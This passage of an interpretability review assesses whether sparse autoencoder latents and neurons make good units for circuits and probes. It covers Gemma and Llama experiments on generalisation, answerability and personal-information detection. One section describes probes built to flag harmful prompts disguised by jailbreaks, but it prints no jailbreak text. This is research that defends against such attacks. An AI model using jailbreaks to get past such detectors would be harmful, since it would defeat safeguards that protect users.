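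$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,h$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Marks and colleagues used the entries of the output as their MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues used the entries of $h$. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which gives individual entries a reason to be meaningful. The final multiplication by $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ mixes them together.

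On the same four agreement tasks, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. Scoring neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients then closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The comparison used generic SAEs from Llama Scope and allowed error nodes. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

The comparison treats one kind of activation at a time and apparently leaves the attention heads running normally, so the 200 neurons aren't a complete circuit. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task. Arora and colleagues tried a harder one, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single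 neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Neurons are therefore a useful baseline for comparing generic and task SAEs. They need no training text, leave no error term and don't change with an SAE's random seed. If a task SAE gives a smaller circuit than a generic SAE does, but neurons give one at least as small, circuit size is no reason to train the task SAE. Its latents might still be easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues found that people rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but those neurons included the entries of MLP outputs, which Arora and colleagues found to be poor units for circuits.

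## Do features learned on general text still identify a concept when the data change?

The circuit experiments cover only a few tasks because each takes a lot of work. Probing is much quicker, so researchers can test an SAE on a hundred concepts. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's activations. If an SAE trained on general text contains a concept, a probe that uses only a few of its latents should recognise it in new examples, even ones unlike the probe's training data. In most published comparisons, such probes do worse than probes that use the raw activations, on both familiar and new kinds of data.

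### What a probe can show

The usual raw probe and SAE probe have nearly the same form:

$$P_{\mathrm{raw}} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad P_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in I} \beta_j f_j + b'\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $I$ is the set of chosen latents. In Gemma 2 9B, a raw probe has 3,584 weights to fit, while an SAE probe with one latent has only one. Researchers hoped this restriction would keep SAE probes from learning accidental patterns in the training data. But the SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks.

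Unlike the causal tests on circuits, probing only reads the latents. A latent can detect a concept well but have little effect on the model's answer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the latents that best capture patterns in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Discarding latents with weak output effects made steering with SAEs two to three times better.

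By contrast, the decoder repair by Lim and colleagues improved causal scores on new text but left every latent's strength unchanged, so a probe on those latents would score the same before and after the repair.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a concept that looks very different from one dataset to another: whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31. On 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, they found the individual latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, then tested those latents on other datasets. They did the same with raw probes.

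| Test data | Examples | An unanswerable case | Results at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage doesn't give the date in question | Best latents about 80% accurate, raw probe about 90% |
| IDK | 484 | "Where was the arrest?", with no place given | A few latents matched the raw probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question that the passage doesn't settle | Latents did badly |
| Equations | 2,000 | Values for $n$ and $u$, then a question about $n \times t$ | Several latents and the raw probe did well |
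| Celebrities | 600 | The age of an actor with an invented name | A few latents did well, the raw probe badly |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports in its workshop abstract that the latents' performance on new datasets ranged from "almost random to outperforming residual stream probes". The residual stream probes were also unreliable. Those trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot.

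When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy for every one. The latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at layer 20 were not the ones the SQuAD search had picked. The dictionary therefore had useful latents that someone with labels only for SQuAD would have missed. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new data the combination did no better than the best single latent.

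Luck alone can't explain these matches, since the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 60% on 484 examples. But a latent could score well without representing answerability. For example, a latent for famous actors would be enough on the celebrity questions. The SAE may have several narrow latents and none for the general concept, and the researchers suggest feature splitting as one cause.

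The main results also use each latent's value before the SAE applies its threshold. At that stage a latent is a linear direction, which a raw probe could have learned too. So when a latent transferred better than the raw probe, the benefit came from having fewer directions to choose from. Results with the threshold applied were similar overall, though fewer latents were relevant.

### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

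Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes/no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those latents.

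They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives, so they used this procedure:

1. Train five kinds of raw probe, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.
2. Choose the one that does best on validation data and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Repeat the choice with SAE probes among the candidates, and compare the two test scores.

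With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tested four conditions in which they expected a small set of meaningful latents to be more useful.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
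| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression on raw activations |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with translated text, altered names or other changes | Logistic regression on raw activations did better |

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was not active on the French phrase. It still covers the feature if the list of features specifies the English words, but not if the list specifies the concept in any language.

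Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes were relying on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance for each of three shifted tasks. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop in AUROC seems to come from relevant latents that don't respond to the new data.

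Wider SAEs made little difference, while SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. If rare concepts were the main problem, we would expect wider SAEs to help, though feature splitting could cancel the benefit.

The result also depends on the strength of the raw probes. On the last token, SAE probes beat them on only 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt won 19.6% of the time in a test on 60 datasets. Their win rate fell to 8.7% once the researchers added raw probes that learn which tokens to use. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call their results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

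### Harmful requests in new disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a single, more practical task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some harmful training prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply. Some harmless ones contained a harmful request but only asked for something like its word count. The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as repeating it in capitals.

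A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted prompts. Single SAE latents could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on prompts like the training data but did worse on the shifted ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining data formatted as user messages. The researchers suspected that the SAEs therefore lacked chat-specific features, as Kissane and colleagues had found for refusal. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw probe.

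Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave about the same result as fine-tuning. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning made no significant difference. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's data didn't either, though it should have helped if the concept were missing only because such prompts are rare. But Smith and colleagues caution that their measurements may be too noisy to show small differences.

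They also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction to check whether the information was still anywhere in it. The table shows how far the AUROC of these probes fell below that of probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on the shifted prompts than on familiar data, so testing only on familiar data would have missed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of this loss, and it seems to have helped more by concentrating the concept in fewer latents than by preserving more information.

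This and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. They still recommended fine-tuning a generic SAE on some chat data as the default for chat models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*. They took users' prompts from public collections, had Gemma write the replies and fine-tuned the generic SAEs on the resulting conversations.

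### Is the SAE or the concept to blame?

An SAE probe may do badly because the SAE lacks a feature, or because the human label doesn't match any simple feature in the model. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Samuel Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people keep or discard latents by their meaning. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse results, but that a large gap suggests the SAEs didn't find the right concepts.

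Artificial data can help because the researchers choose the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used different artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Vague human labels therefore can't fully explain why SAEs miss features, since they can also miss features that certainly exist.

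*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data to find out which part of the SAE fails when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. Suppose concept A appears with B in training, and B with C, but A never appears with C. A probe might learn to use B as a sign of A, and then fail when A appears with C.

The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search that found the best latent strengths for each activation. With the true dictionary, this search gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary, it was hardly better than the encoder, so the learned directions were the main problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the encoder was the main problem for task vectors in Gemma, so which part fails may depend on the kind of activation.

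On Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with an older dictionary-learning method that uses the slower search. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.79% for the older method, 95.62% for raw probes and 94.63% for the SAEs. These tests used familiar kinds of data, so they don't show whether the older method would keep its small lead if the data changed.

### A shift on which SAE probes did better

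Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a clear exception. The interpretability company Goodfire and the technology company Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent. They trained probes on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. Their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B had about 33,000 latents and was trained on general English and Japanese web text.

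The SAE probes found more of the personal information in real messages than any raw probe, including those that learned which tokens to use. A small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes when a detection had to match the exact text, and better when a partial match was enough.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies, including a larger shift in the data, a smaller dictionary and the use of Japanese. On English data alone, the SAE probes had no advantage even before the shift. The best SAE probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it had access to all the latents. Its success shows that a generic SAE can make information easier to use on new data, but it doesn't show that one latent or a small group of latents represents personal information.

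### Do newer training methods help?

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAEs more robust. Words that often occur together encourage feature absorption, so the researchers replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running the language model on it. They then trained the SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss.

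Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents were trained on 500 million tokens of web text and tested on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. At an L0 of 20, masking raised average AUROC by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Raw probes still did better on both models.

The improvement may not be reliable. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report results on shifted data at only one sparsity level and don't report how much results vary between seeds. In ordinary probing on Gemma, masking raised accuracy by 4 points at an L0 of 40 but slightly lowered it at 20, 80 and 160. Masking did reduce absorption at an L0 of 20, though it also slightly lowered explained variance.

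*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces another design that beats earlier SAEs clearly on SAEBench's probing tasks but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues had earlier compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend that wasn't statistically significant. So far, newer training methods have at best narrowed the gap between SAEs and raw probes on shifted data.

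### Discovering unknown concepts

All these tests start with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. A raw probe needs labels for a particular concept, whereas an SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts without needing any labels.

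In one example, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those latents. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to find hypotheses, because they can then label the texts for the concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The "living room" latent fails as a detector in French, but researchers could still use it to find the right phrase. Similarly, researchers used generic latents to form a hypothesis about how the IOI circuit marks position, then confirmed it by patching.

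SAEs also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones because only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and these corrections probably helped the raw probes generalise too. Raw probes can also reveal such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones, then reached the same conclusion by checking which tokens most activated a raw probe.

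Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work with known concepts, such as detecting harmful requests, more important. Their argument also works better for unreliable latents than for missing ones. If a generic SAE has no latent for the order of the names in an IOI prompt, researchers won't discover that order matters by reading through its latents.
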